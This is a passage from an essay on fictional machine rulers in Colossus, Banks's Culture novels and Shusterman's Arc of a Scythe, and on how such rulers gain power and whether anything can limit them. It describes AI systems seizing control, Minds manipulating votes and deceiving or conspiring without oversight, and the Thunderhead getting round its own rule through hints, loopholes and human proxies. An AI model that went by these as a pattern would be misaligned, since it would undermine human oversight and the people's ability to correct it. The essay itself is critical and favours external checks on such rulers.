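Sci-fi Interfaces makes the fullest defence of Colossus, although it ends by calling the machine a failure. It argues that we snatch a toddler from a busy road without asking and intervene when addiction makes people a danger to themselves, and that a machine that could foresee nuclear war might see humanity in the same way. According to the blog, war has killed between 150 million and a billion people throughout history, and a machine that thinks in numbers would sacrifice a million people to save a billion.

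The numbers do favour Colossus by a wide margin if deaths are all that count. Suppose Los Angeles has 2.5 million inhabitants and a nuclear war would kill a billion people. Destroying the city would then save lives on average if it lowered the chance of war by more than

2,500,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.25%.

Colossus's rule as a whole has plausibly lowered the risk by more than that, but the calculation has to use only the reduction that comes from destroying Los Angeles. When Colossus fires, it has already found the sabotage and still controls the missiles, so it might have frightened the plotters just as well by destroying an empty stretch of desert. The benefits of its rule can't justify destroying the city if Colossus could have kept control without doing so.

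### The case against

Colossus monitors electronic communications worldwide, and in the film it does so through more than 100,000 remote sensors and communication devices. Nobody can vote it out or appeal its decisions, which it rarely explains. According to Sci-fi Interfaces, a humane machine would have used some of its enormous resources to show people its forecasts and the alternatives it had rejected.

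Ruling by threat doesn't by itself rule out benevolence, because every state with a prison does it to some extent. A state with a decent legal system announces in advance what it will punish, tries to punish only the people responsible, and gives the accused a hearing. Colossus punishes a city for what some technicians did to a warhead. It also lets the film's plotters believe their scheme is working until it is ready to make an example of them.

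This is bad for deterrence as well as unjust. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1960s, pointed out that a threat works only if the person threatened believes that giving in will spare them. In the film, the Soviets say they were trying to restore the link but couldn't do so in time. Colossus lets its missile hit Siberia anyway, which gives people less reason to cooperate.

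The defence also assumes that humanity was heading for nuclear war without Colossus. The real Cold War ended without a machine dictator, which Sci-fi Interfaces partly credits to patient diplomacy and to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computerised warning of American missiles to be false. A supporter of Colossus could still say that we were lucky, since surviving once doesn't show that the odds were good. But Petrov's example weakens their case, because the luck was having a human in a position to doubt a machine.

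Colossus may well aim at people's good, and in that limited sense it could be a benevolent ruler. But its treatment of individuals is much harder to call benevolent, because it kills innocent people when it has other ways to keep the peace.

### What the sequels change

*The Fall of Colossus* (1974) begins five years later. Colossus has abolished war and poverty, so it has kept its main promises, and a movement called the Sect worships it. Forbin has accepted its rule. But Colossus behaves worse than before. The description by the novel's publisher, Hachette, mentions a ban on art and constant surveillance. Colossus also runs experiments to learn about human emotion. In one, described by Dellinger, it tests whether an artist will give his life to try to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. It sends Cleo, now Forbin's wife, to a research centre where it stages the abduction of the Sabine women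 with real captives. Forbin joins the resistance and helps to disable Colossus, using instructions sent by radio from Mars. He then learns that Colossus had been preparing to defend the Earth against the Martians, who are on their way.

In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians demand half the Earth's oxygen, which would kill about a quarter of humanity. Forbin's allies reactivate the original Colossus to stop them, but it sides with the Martians. It reasons that people will need Mars as a refuge when the Sun swells and engulfs the Earth, which astronomers expect to happen in several billion years. Colossus is at first willing to accept the deaths for the sake of extremely distant descendants, but it later negotiates a slower extraction that spares human life. Forbin is killed destroying the oxygen collector, and Colossus remains humanity's guardian until people have learned enough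 to guard themselves.

The ending is more favorable to Colossus than the first novel was, mainly because Jones added a Martian invasion that only a machine like Colossus could counter. Without the invasion, disabling Colossus would have been a liberation. Colossus's promise to step aside one day is new and would matter a lot, but presumably Colossus will decide when people are ready.

### A seizure of power in full view

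Jones's novel shows the transition to machine rule in more detail than most such stories. A reader can identify the President's last safe chance to refuse, just before he handed over the missiles, and can see why cutting the link came too late. In Asimov's story, nobody can even establish that a takeover has happened. The University of Southern California commentary *Colossus* describes the President as bizarrely complacent and notes that the scientists, especially Forbin, largely escape blame. The President's complacency may be the most useful part of the plot, because none of the later steps would have been possible if he had kept a way to switch the machine off.

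Jones still gives his ruler favorable conditions. Colossus never mistakes a flock of birds for an attack, and it merges with Guardian instead of fighting it. It also keeps its word. Its power depends on carrying out its threats, and Schelling's point gives it a reason to spare people who obey. Neither reason requires it to end famine. In the film it predicts that people will defend it out of self-interest, so it might feed them to win their support. But Jones has it abolish poverty even though it would need that support less as its own machines took over more tasks.

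## How do the Minds of the Culture govern?

In the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, many superintelligent machines called Minds hold power, and none of them commands the rest. Colossus, by contrast, merges with the only machine that could have opposed it. The Culture is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Most of them live on Orbitals, artificial rings three million kilometres across that orbit a star. A machine at the centre of each ring, called the Hub and often a Mind, runs its transport, factories and communications. Other Minds have starships for bodies, and the largest ships carry millions of people.

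Inside the Culture, the Minds rule almost entirely without threats. They give people nearly anything they ask for, rarely punish anyone, and mostly seem fond of the humans in their care. It is much less clear what those humans could do if they wanted the Minds to stop ruling.

### A constitution without laws

*A few notes on The Culture*, an essay Banks posted to an internet newsgroup in 1994, explains how such a society might run itself. It has no money, because machines too simple to be conscious make everything people need. It has no laws either, only manners. If someone behaves badly, people stop speaking to them, leave them off party lists and publish sarcastic anonymous articles about them on the information network. A murderer is offered treatment and followed for life by a slap-drone, a small robot that makes sure they never kill again. Killing an AI also counts as murder if its whole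 personality is lost.

The Culture makes political decisions by referendum. Anyone may propose a vote on any issue at any time, and every citizen has one vote. If an issue concerns only part of a habitat, any human or machine who can reasonably claim to be affected by the result may vote. A Hub or some other machine usually carries out the decision and monitors it, while people take turns as liaison officers. One of the few rules the Culture follows strictly is that the more a person wants power, the less of it they should get. Most would-be emperors end up playing elaborate virtual-reality games. A determined one can take a starship without a Mind and try to become the god of a less advanced planet, but Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, will follow them and stop them from hurting anyone.

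The slap-drone must be compulsory, although Banks says that nothing in the Culture is. The philosopher Joseph Heath describes it as involuntary in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017). He calls it a plausible extrapolation from electronic ankle bracelets and argues that it removes the need for a criminal justice system, and so for one of the main functions of the state. But besides preventing further crimes, courts decide whether the accused committed the act and whether it was a crime. The Culture can probably establish who did it, since nearly everyone carries a terminal, a device that keeps them in touch with the machines. Deciding whether it was a crime is harder without written laws, because somebody still has to judge whether a particular killing was self-defence. When parents mistreat a child, Banks has the people around them step in, usually with a Mind's help and after a small local vote.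 He describes no equivalent for a suspected murderer.

Voting works even less well aboard a starship, where the ship itself is the government. Banks says that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. The ships don't need a crew, and he describes the status of the humans on board as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, finds that humans and machines count equally as persons, but that the humans depend on the Minds much as children depend on their parents. She notes that frightening stories in the Culture traditionally begin with someone losing their terminal, as ours might begin with a child straying from the path in the woods.

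### What is a vote worth?

A referendum gives people power if they can find out what they are voting on and if somebody then carries out their decision. In the Culture, machines both inform the voters and carry out the decision. Government ministers are in a slightly similar position, since they rely on civil servants for information and results, but they can read a newspaper, commission an outside report or move an official who keeps getting things wrong. Citizens of the Culture who distrust their Hub can ask another Mind, which is about the only expert second opinion available.

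A Hub would not need to falsify a result in order to control it. Banks thinks an Orbital might eventually hold 50 billion people. Suppose they all vote, and a proposal is about to lose by 49.99% to 50.01%. The number of people who would have to change their minds is just over

50,000,000,000 × 0.01% = 5,000,000,

or one voter in ten thousand. A machine that talks to everyone on the Orbital every day could surely find five million waverers and tell each of them something true and relevant. Asimov's Machines did something similar when they adjusted their advice to allow for each executive's disobedience. The method wouldn't reverse a landslide, but a ruler with enough patience could also influence opinion long before anyone called a vote.

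The Minds even designed Marain, the language in which people argue about the proposal. In a 2010 interview that Roberts (2014) published in *Strange Horizons*, Banks said that Marain encourages its speakers to think clearly, rationally and even humanely, and he conceded that this made it less than culturally neutral. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, the critic Alan Jacobs (2009) points out that a drone in *The Player of Games* notices the hero's personality changing once he spends his days speaking a foreign language instead of Marain. Every human language also has some influence on its speakers, but no human government has designed a language from scratch and then held referenda in it.

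The best evidence that votes matter comes from the war in *Consider Phlebas* between the Culture and the Idirans, a religious empire. Ships and habitats each voted on whether to fight. The minority who voted against the war declared themselves neutral, and many never rejoined. Millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals still belong to this Peace faction. By Heath's account the war caused 851.4 billion casualties, so a vote to stay out mattered a great deal.

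The freedom to leave protected the Peace faction more than voting did, since it lost the vote. In Banks's view, leaving is much easier in space than on a planet, because a self-sufficient habitat can move away. An individual can leave too, but only if a ship will carry them, and nearly every Culture ship that travels between the stars is a Mind. Dissenting humans therefore need at least one Mind that supports them, or at least doesn't object.

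Banks himself sets a demanding standard for this. In the same essay, he defends planned economies but says the real ones always lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of ordinary citizens in setting the goals and designing the plans. The Culture's referenda could easily make participation continual, but it's hard to see how it could be decisive. *A Political History of the Future* (2018), an essay on the series, observes of the covert operations described below that readers can't tell whether Banks wants them to approve or be horrified, and nobody has asked the citizens.

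### How to recruit a citizen

*The Player of Games* (1988) shows what the Culture does when it wants something from a person it can't pay or give orders to. Jernau Gurgeh is a celebrated game-player bored with winning. A bad-tempered drone called Mawhrin-Skel offers to help him cheat in a match against a talented girl, and he gives in. It then threatens to expose him unless he helps it get back into Special Circumstances, the branch of Contact that handles espionage and covert operations. Contact, meanwhile, wants him to travel to the Empire of Azad, a cruel and rigidly unequal state, and play the immensely complicated board game that decides who becomes emperor.

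The mission takes five years. Gurgeh beats the Emperor, and the Empire, which was held together by the game, collapses. On the last page, the drone who went with him turns out to be Mawhrin-Skel in another body. Special Circumstances had set up the blackmail to recruit Gurgeh.

The blackmail relies on the Culture's mild way of enforcing its rules, through gossip and party invitations. Gurgeh has no salary to lose and no prison to fear, but as a famous player he would lose nearly everything he cares about if he were caught cheating. The state only had to arrange for him to deserve the usual social punishment.

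Special Circumstances had a reasonable case for deceiving Gurgeh. A drone shows him the Empire's private broadcasts of torture, which make it hard to regret the Empire's fall. One man was deceived, but he came home safely and arguably enjoyed the game of his life, and billions of people escaped a vicious government without an invasion. That is much better than anything Colossus offered. But Special Circumstances could have told Gurgeh the truth and asked him. It presumably thought he would refuse, or play worse if he knew, and nobody could overrule it. *Utopias Module Week 12* (2008), a set of university course notes, describes him as a typical citizen who doesn't know much about what goes on at the Culture's edges, which implies that the typical voter doesn't know much about it either.

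### How Minds police one another

If humans can't supervise the Minds, other Minds might, and *Excession* (1996) is largely about how well this works. A black sphere appears in space and resists every attempt to examine it. An informal group of Minds takes charge of the response without asking anyone. Some Minds see an opportunity to deal with the Affront, a jovial species that treats cruelty as a sport. According to *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018), they manipulate the Affront into trying to seize the sphere with stolen Culture warships, which would give the Culture an excuse for open war. They believe they have a moral duty to end the Affront's brutality.

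Nobody holds a referendum on this. The human characters are mostly occupied with a love affair that ended forty years earlier, and Fetlińska finds them so superficial that she wonders whether they are there mainly to keep readers from feeling lost. The Minds' plots involve hiding whole civilisations from one another, while the humans' plots result in practical jokes and petty jealousies.

Other Minds push back. Two of them become suspicious and start comparing notes. The *Sleeper Service*, a ship that most of its peers regard as a harmless eccentric, has secretly built an enormous fleet, which it uses to stop the Affront. A ship that helped the Affront steal the warships destroys itself, apparently from guilt. This resistance comes too late to prevent the war that the conspiracy was meant to start.

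Ostracism is the more ordinary check. Any Mind could read people's thoughts without their permission, and only a very strong taboo keeps those thoughts private. The *Grey Area*, a ship in the same novel, breaks this taboo to track down those responsible for genocide, and it torments one old officer in his dreams. The other ships shun it and call it by an obscene nickname. Humans apply the same social pressure to each other, and its use here shows how seriously Minds take the rule. But it doesn't stop the *Grey Area* from reading minds, and Special Circumstances still gives the ship work when it proves useful.

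According to Banks, newly made AIs with dangerous personalities can choose to cooperate in being redesigned, accept a more limited role, or go into exile under similar limits.

How much safety this provides depends on whether Minds make their mistakes independently. Suppose nine Minds have to decide by majority whether to start a war, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring it. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least five get it wrong is

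P(5 or more of 9) ≈ 0.0009,

or roughly one in 1,100, which is far better than trusting any single Mind. If all nine share the same blind spot, they go wrong together and the chance is still 10%. Adding more Minds wouldn't help. Other AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for nearly all of its history, so some shared blind spots seem likely. The conspirators in *Excession* are a worrying case because their motive is so respectable. Most Minds would agree that the Affront are cruel and that someone ought to do something about it. A Mind that wanted to enslave humanity would have far more trouble finding allies.

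Nobody outside the Minds checks them as a group. The closest thing to a human check may be the Referrers, a few people with extraordinary intuition. Joseph Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, describes one of them, Fal 'Ngeestra, as someone the Culture turns to for help with intractable problems. She can give advice but has no veto.

### The Chelgrian war and the argument from statistics

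In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Minds make a mistake that kills billions of people. The Chelgrians are a species with a strict caste system. Contact decides that the castes are holding them back and secretly encourages a movement for equality. The movement succeeds, and civil war follows. The Culture then admits what it did.

Banks told Roberts that he had always meant the Culture's dirty work to have a statistical justification. The Culture had to be able to prove that it was generally doing the right thing, even when it interfered without permission. When Roberts asked whether the Chelgrian disaster showed that the whole approach was flawed, Banks said no, because nobody gets it right every time, even with very good statistics and the best intentions. He said the Culture adds the failure to its statistics, so that later interventions take fewer risks and are more likely to work. He added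 that the Culture is horrified by what happened and that such failures are nearly unique.

The argument needs failures to be very rare indeed. Suppose a disaster costs five billion lives and a typical success saves a hundred million. Interventions then do more good than harm only if the success rate is above

5,000,000,000 ÷ (5,000,000,000 + 100,000,000) ≈ 98%.

Establishing a rate that high takes many cases. If the true failure rate were 2%, a run of 150 interventions without a disaster would still occur about 5% of the time, so the Minds would need a clean record at least that long before they could be fairly confident of doing better. They may well have one, since the Culture is nine thousand years old and its galaxy contains tens of thousands of species that might develop space travel. Banks's defence is stronger for the Culture than it would be for any human government, because no human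 government has had 150 comparable countries to intervene in.

The Minds also need to know what would have happened if they had done nothing. In the novella "The State of the Art", a Culture ship visits Earth in 1977. Diziet Sma, one of its crew, argues for stepping in to help, and a colleague recommends destroying the planet. The ship decides to leave Earth alone as a control group. This is sensible science, but it leaves several billion people without help so that the Minds can measure how much good they are doing elsewhere.

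Even convincing figures wouldn't settle who should have made the decision. On an Orbital, everyone who can reasonably claim to be affected gets a vote. The Chelgrians were affected most, but Contact didn't tell them there was anything to vote on. The proof Banks has in mind also seems to be one the Culture gives itself. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), Sma is less confident than Banks. She tells a recruit named Zakalwe that Special Circumstances thinks it can prove it is right but can never be sure. When he says this might sound like an excuse for bad behaviour, she concedes that it may be one.

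Jacobs asks why the Minds failed to foresee the war. He thinks that either Banks was careless or a Mind that can manage an Orbital of thirty billion people still can't predict what people will do in a conflict. If the second is right, the Minds are good at handling people who speak their language and use their drugs (Culture citizens have glands that release mood-changing chemicals on command) but much worse at handling everyone else. Peace within the Culture would then be weaker evidence of the Minds' wisdom than it seems, because they have had thousands of years to shape the people they govern.

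Jacobs is also disturbed by the end of the novel, in which the Culture sends a shape-changing weapon to kill a Chelgrian agent. It kills him with great cruelty and then stays for a while to look at the body. There are no witnesses, so the cruelty can't deter anyone. Jacobs wonders whether something has gone wrong inside Special Circumstances, but nobody in the Culture appears to be investigating.

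### Liberal utopia, empire or contagion

Jacobs calls the Culture liberalism on the largest possible scale. He compares Special Circumstances to the locked closet in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", where a whole city's happiness depends on the misery of one child. He also compares the Culture's foreign policy to that of George W. Bush, whom Banks despised, because both set out to spread a good system by force. Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, similarly argues that the Culture is an idealised version of our own liberal societies and so shares their temptation to use illiberal means for liberal ends.

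The comparison with Omelas is a little unfair. In Le Guin's story, the child's suffering keeps Omelas happy, whereas people on an Orbital would still have their houses and parties if Contact closed. But Banks wrote in *Consider Phlebas* that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was the urge not to feel useless, and that its good works were the sole justification for its easy life. Jacobs answers that a utopia without internal struggles will always need to find some outside, and that it therefore requires enemies. It would be closer to the text to say that it requires people to help, though the Culture's help badly harmed the Chelgrians.

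Heath builds a theory on that passage. He argues that most human cultures survive because they are useful. For example, a society under constant attack admires courage, and one that runs on factory shifts values punctuality. But modern societies have increasingly settled on the same institutions, markets and bureaucracies, so their cultures compete less on usefulness and more on appeal. In Banks's future, machines have solved every practical problem, so cultures compete only on appeal, and the one that is best at spreading wins. The Culture reproduces through Contact, which finds other societies and makes them more like the Culture. This work gives the Culture's citizens a sense of purpose, so they want to keep doing it. Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the machine collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs every species it meets, except that the Culture believes it is only there to help.

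This explains why such a comfortable civilisation can't leave its neighbours alone, which the essay on the constitution leaves rather vague. It is less successful as an accusation. One reader replied beneath Heath's essay that every society tries to reproduce itself, so the comparison with the Borg would apply to all of them. A value that spreads because it is attractive can still be right, as most people would say of the abolition of slavery. Banks insisted that Contact avoids turning other civilisations into miniature Cultures and that the Culture discourages immigration because it looks too much like colonialism.

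Heath quotes Beychae, a character in *Use of Weapons*, who suspects that the Culture thinks machines should run every civilisation and observes that "Fewer people want that." If Beychae is right, the Minds have an interest in the interventions they judge, which extend the rule of machines like themselves and keep their own citizens content. They may be scrupulously fair, but a human official with the same interests would have to withdraw from the decision.

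Norman rejects the charge of empire. He sees the Culture as a process of continual self-improvement, though he accepts that the structure that gives its citizens their freedom could be used to build an empire. He thinks the Culture avoids this by constantly examining itself. Its confession to the Chelgrians supports him, since empires don't usually admit such things voluntarily. But the Culture examined itself only after the war, and it had not involved the Chelgrians beforehand. Norman's safeguard might make the Culture a well-meaning power that learns from its mistakes, but its legitimacy depends on whether the people affected by its actions ever get a say in them.

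Paul Graham Raven, a critic who says Banks was a huge influence on his decision to write, began rereading all of Banks's science fiction in November 2026, guided by Jacobs's essay. In *cultural critique commencing*, Raven wants to explain how left-wing fans and free-market technology magnates can both hold up the Culture as a model. He suggests that both groups are closer to the liberal centre than they would like to think. He sets Banks's own politics aside and focuses on what the novels show, which seems wise, given that Banks told Roberts "La Culture: c'est moi". Raven argues that few utopias reveal so much of their ugly side, and that a reader has to ignore a lot to find this one inspiring.

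"Liberal" probably fits the Culture's foreign policy better than its economy, which has no money or private property. Banks preferred to call its politics socialist or communitarian. Rumpala (2012), in *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, describes the Culture as resting on anarchist principles, with intelligent machines largely responsible for managing the community's affairs. The Culture may appeal to readers with such different politics because the Minds do the governing, so anarchists who admire the absence of police and socialists who admire the absence of poverty don't have to explain who would do the work.

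### Does abundance dissolve politics?

The series supports the belief that people will have little to fight about once there is enough of everything. Brown (2012), in *Chris Brown on The Hydrogen Sonata*, calls the Culture a genuine utopia and notes that it draws free energy from the space between universes. Spufford (2013), in *Iain M Banks’ Universe*, admires it as a serious attempt to imagine life beyond necessity, where conflicts come from people's characters rather than their circumstances.

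Some things are still scarce. In *Look to Windward*, so many people want to hear a new symphony in person that they trade favours for tickets. They invite people they can't stand to dinner and even agree to go camping with them, and the Hub remarks that they have reinvented money. Gurgeh is already winning his match when he cheats, because he wants a perfect victory that would set him above every other player. Jacobs takes such episodes as a sign that no society can be free of scarcity. That may be so, but shortages of this kind don't cause revolutions, and they do little to weaken Banks's optimism.

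The harder disputes in the novels are about what the Culture should do with its power. The Idirans fought for their religion, the Affront's enemies wanted to end cruelty, and the Chelgrian intervention was about equality. None of these conflicts was over resources, so more energy would not have settled them. Abundance can also weaken people's influence over their rulers. Human rulers have often had to bargain with their subjects for taxes, soldiers and labour. The Minds need none of these, so a general strike on an Orbital would put no pressure on them.

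The series also encourages the belief that machine power can be gentle and shared among many machines. Compared with Colossus or the humanoids, the Minds make this look very attractive. A citizen can refuse advice, switch homes, or ask a ship to leave them behind on a primitive planet. In "The State of the Art", a man named Linter asks to be left behind, and the ship agrees because, although it thinks he is wrong, it can't honestly call him mad. But the decision is the ship's, and Linter would have no one to appeal to if it refused.

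Having many Minds is better than having one, as the *Sleeper Service* shows. But humans benefit only if the Minds disagree often enough to catch each other's mistakes while nearly all of them still care about people. Banks writes both conditions into the Culture. His Minds lie, conspire, sulk and kill themselves, but he never wrote about a Culture in which most of them had lost interest in humans.

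## Can a machine ruler be bound by limits on its own power?

The Minds of the Culture keep a few customs, such as not reading people's thoughts, and shun any Mind that breaks them. In Neal Shusterman's Arc of a Scythe trilogy for teenagers, *Scythe* (2016), *Thunderhead* (2018) and *The Toll* (2019), an artificial intelligence called the Thunderhead runs everything on Earth except death. Humans called scythes decide who dies, and the Thunderhead may not interfere with them, however badly they behave. This rule is much stricter than the Minds' customs, and nobody is strong enough to enforce it.

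### Everything except death

The Thunderhead developed from today's cloud storage and replaced human governments because it did their work better. Shusterman's fictional world has no war, poverty or disease, and doctors can revive almost anyone who dies in an accident. To slow population growth, each scythe must kill, or "glean", five people a week, and the Thunderhead may not revive them.

The study guide SparkNotes quotes the reason for this arrangement from the journal of Curie, a veteran scythe. Taking a life was "an act of conscience and consciousness", and nobody could prove that the Thunderhead had either. That uncertainty was enough for the founders of the scythedom, as the order is called. Curie doesn't regret their decision, but she often wonders whether the Thunderhead would have done a better job.

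The separation works in both directions. Scythes may search the Thunderhead's records but, as LitCharts notes, they can't ask it for advice as everyone else does. When the two sides have to talk, they use the confessional of an old cathedral. According to *Nimbus agents*, a page on the fan-written Arc of Scythe Wiki, the scythe sits on the right and a Nimbus agent, one of the Thunderhead's human representatives, sits on the left. A go-between in the middle passes the scythe's message to the agent, who answers only if doing so wouldn't breach the separation.

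The Thunderhead also refuses to speak to people it classes as "unsavory", mostly those who enjoy breaking minor rules, but it still looks after them. According to Bookishelf's review *Thunderhead by Neal Shusterman*, it runs a deliberately inefficient Office of Unsavory Affairs, with queues and a pointless interview, to give people who need to defy a system one worth despising.

The Thunderhead has set aside one charter region on each continent with different laws, which anyone may join or leave. Arc of a Scythe Wiki lists most of them. In Nepal nobody may have a job, and everyone gets a larger basic income. In part of Antarctica the Thunderhead linked all the residents' minds, which people call the closest it has come to a mistake, and it now links them only while they dream. Texas has few laws and no cameras inside homes, because the Thunderhead wanted to find out whether switching the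 cameras off would make ruling harder. Texans have more privacy than anyone else, but they will lose it if the Thunderhead ends the experiment.

### Hard, enforced and self-imposed limits

A limit on a ruler can be hard, enforced or self-imposed. A ruler cannot break a hard limit, as Asimov's robots are supposed to be unable to break the First Law. It could break an enforced limit, but others are strong enough to stop or punish it, as a court and a legislature can with a president. If it broke a self-imposed limit, nobody could stop or punish it, so the limit lasts only as long as the ruler chooses to keep it.

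The ban on interfering with scythes is self-imposed, or nearly so. Bookishelf calls it "a rule the Thunderhead wrote for itself". The Thunderhead controls the world's locks, cameras and power grid, and the scythes have no weapon that could hurt it. LitCharts' *Surveillance, Corruption, and Justice* instead suggests a hard limit, describing the Thunderhead as unable, by design, to watch or record anything to do with scythes. This is hard to reconcile with the second novel, in which the Thunderhead knows about a plot to kill two scythes and notices which experts another scythe has summoned to her apartment.

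The Thunderhead does have one hard limit. Its founders programmed it to ignore a patch of the Pacific, where they hid a fail-safe in case the scythes became corrupt. Two researchers eventually notice that planes never cross this area, and they find the Marshall Islands there on an old map. A camera has been recording them, so the Thunderhead learns of the blind spot too. Shocked, it asks how it can be a perfect steward "if I have imperfect information". It gives the coordinates, without explanation, to some of its former agents, who sail there. According to the fan encyclopaedia, 834 of them die on the journey and 143 survive. The survivors build what the Thunderhead wants built and lay a cable to the edge of the blind spot so that it can reach the islands. The limit worked for centuries only because the Thunderhead didn't know about it and so had no reason to use people to get around it.

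In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign can't be subject to its own laws, because it can release itself from any limit it sets. Odysseus understood this when he wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast instead of relying on a promise to stay put, and he told them to ignore him if he begged. The Thunderhead has no one who could restrain it this way, since all its agents work for it.

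Hobbes may be too strict, because people do keep promises that nobody can enforce. Kirkus Reviews' *The Toll* mentions that the Thunderhead has been silent towards scythes for centuries, which is a better record than most human governments could show. But it had little reason to speak to them as long as they were mostly decent. A ruler that would always keep the rule and one that would keep it only while it was convenient would both have stayed silent, so we can't tell from the record which kind the Thunderhead is.

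### The warning to Greyson Tolliver

Greyson is eighteen and training to be a Nimbus agent. His parents neglected him, so the Thunderhead largely raised him. Early in his training, an agent named Traxler calls him in to remind him of the rules about scythes, which every child knows, and spends most of an hour on them. Traxler then mentions a "credible threat" to the lives of Scythe Curie and her young colleague Scythe Anastasia, and asks what would happen to a student who warned them. Greyson says the academy would expel the student for good, and he doesn't know how to find the scythes anyway. Traxler tells him the name of their house and adds that the address would be easy to look up.

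Greyson throws himself in front of the scythes' car, which hits him about ten feet short of a wire connected to explosives. After doctors revive him, the academy expels him and the Thunderhead classes him as unsavory, so it can no longer speak to the boy it raised. He later kneels in a chapel and begs the Thunderhead for a sign. It blacks out the whole city for 1.3 seconds, but his eyes are shut and he misses it.

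The Thunderhead obeyed the letter of its rule here. It never contacted a scythe, and Traxler did nothing worse than describe the law and a threat. But Simon Teen (2019), the publisher's own recap, treats the lecture as an obvious hint, and SuperSummary, another study guide, describes Greyson as the Thunderhead's way of sidestepping its own rules. It is hard to disagree. Without the rule, the Thunderhead would have called Curie. Suppose that a call was certain to save the two scythes, and that the Thunderhead, having raised Greyson, was 95% sure he would act on a hint. The rule then lowered their chance of rescue by

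100% − 95% = 5 percentage points.

It did little else to restrain the Thunderhead, and Greyson suffered nearly all the consequences of keeping up appearances. An old precedent is Henry II of England, who is supposed to have asked aloud who would rid him of Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury. Four knights then murdered Becket in 1170, and few people have thought that the lack of a direct order cleared Henry.

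By reporting the bomb and saving Curie, the Thunderhead took a side in the sort of struggle it was supposed to stay out of. A scythe is behind the attacks, and Curie's allies think the motive was to remove the likeliest next leader of their region. A defender of the Thunderhead could say that the founders wanted to keep it out of decisions about who should die, and that reporting a bomb isn't such a decision. That would be a good answer if the bombers were ordinary criminals, but it doesn't address the Thunderhead's part in this struggle.

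### A conversation with a dead apprentice

In *Scythe*, the Thunderhead talks to Anastasia, then an apprentice named Citra Terranova, while she is deadish. SparkNotes calls this exploiting a loophole, presumably that a dead apprentice doesn't count as a member of the scythedom. The Thunderhead tells Citra that it can't interfere but can make her aware, and that she often plays an important part in its forecasts. When she presses it about the death of her teacher, Scythe Faraday, it reluctantly gives her the name Gerald Van der Gans, because it has worked out that she would learn it anyway.

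This test seems fair, since telling someone what they would have found out anyway should change little except when they find out. But only the Thunderhead can do the calculation. The test also doesn't cover what the Thunderhead tells Citra about her importance, which she could hardly have learned from anyone else. She takes this seriously enough to repeat it later to Rowan Damisch, who trained alongside her. The Thunderhead later has a similar talk with Rowan while he is deadish, and puts his chance of affecting world events at 39%.

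The Thunderhead evaded the limit here too, and more directly than it did with Greyson. The conversation harmed nobody, but the founders wanted scythes to work without the Thunderhead's guidance, and it was guiding a future scythe.

### The ruler as its own judge

By the second novel Rowan, who never qualified as a scythe, has killed 13 corrupt ones and burned their bodies so that nobody can revive them. SuperSummary's *Thunderhead* recounts how Xenocrates, the scythes' regional leader, goes to the confessional to ask why the Thunderhead hasn't stopped Rowan. The agent replies that Rowan counts as a scythe because he has a scythe's ring. When Xenocrates protests that the scythes can't catch him and need help, the agent answers that this is "not the Thunderhead's problem".

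The Thunderhead applies its rule strictly when Rowan threatens scythes' lives, leaving scythes like Goddard, who enjoys killing, to him. When bombers threaten Curie and Anastasia, whom it calls "a scythe beloved to me", it applies the rule very loosely and protects them. SuperSummary describes its failure to act against Rowan as a kind of indirect involvement, which seems right. An independent court might have ruled that a stolen ring doesn't make its holder a scythe. The Thunderhead has no such court above it, so it can keep its rule perfectly and still get much of what it wants.

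### Keeping the rule while people die

Late in the second novel, the world council of scythes bars Goddard from becoming a regional leader. The council meets on Endura, the scythes' floating island, which is outside the Thunderhead's jurisdiction. Goddard sinks the island. He has had the sea creatures around it reprogrammed to eat the people in the water, which leaves no bodies to revive. According to Stacy's recap on Book Series Recaps, the Thunderhead screams for ten minutes through every siren and alarm on Earth. It then classes everyone except Greyson as unsavory and stops speaking to them. Bookishelf calls this a punishment on a planetary scale and "unmistakably, a sulk". The Thunderhead decides who is unsavory, so it can punish all of humanity with a rule that had seemed to limit the Thunderhead itself.

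The killing gets worse in the third novel, where Goddard has 30,000 spectators gleaned in a stadium. The Thunderhead must either keep its rule and let people die whom it could have saved, or break the rule to save them and thereby show that the rule bound the Thunderhead only while it could tolerate the results.

Breaking a rule in an emergency doesn't always destroy trust. Someone who misses lunch to pull a child out of a river can still be trusted to keep promises, but their friends can check that the rescue happened. The founders kept the Thunderhead away from killing because nobody could check its conscience. A machine without a conscience could be just as confident that it had found a justified exception, so a machine's confidence can't be the reason to allow one. Shusterman conceded part of this in a 2016 interview with BookPage, where he said that it is difficult to trust something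 as opaque as artificial intelligence.

The case for breaking the rule is also strong. The founders gave the job of killing to humans because humans have consciences, and by the third novel Goddard is recruiting scythes who don't seem to have any. Prometheus, a founder and the first head of the scythedom, might have approved of a rescue. In a journal entry summarised by LitCharts' *Scythe*, he hopes that the Thunderhead will help the scythes if they ever need it.

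The founders could have added an exception to the rule against interfering with scythes, letting the Thunderhead stop any scythe who kills more than the quota allows. It could then have acted against Goddard without breaking its word. But someone other than the Thunderhead would have had to decide when a scythe had exceeded the quota, and the scythes could hardly be trusted to do that. The Thunderhead's hints are a poor substitute for such an exception, because they save Curie and Anastasia from the bomb but not Endura, and anyone who learned what happened to Greyson would stop relying on the rule.

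### Right by definition

Neal Shusterman wanted an AI that wasn't a villain. In *‘Thunderhead’ author Neal Shusterman discusses the future of artificial intelligence* (2018), an essay for the fan site Hypable, he lists films in which machines turn on people, then adds *Transcendence*, in which people destroy a benevolent AI because they fear what it might become. He writes that the Thunderhead, the AI in his novel, is incapable of error and that every choice it makes is right by definition. He told Publishers Weekly that the threat in the story comes from humans, because the scythedom is corruptible in a way the Thunderhead is not.

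This makes the limit much harder to justify. Roughly,

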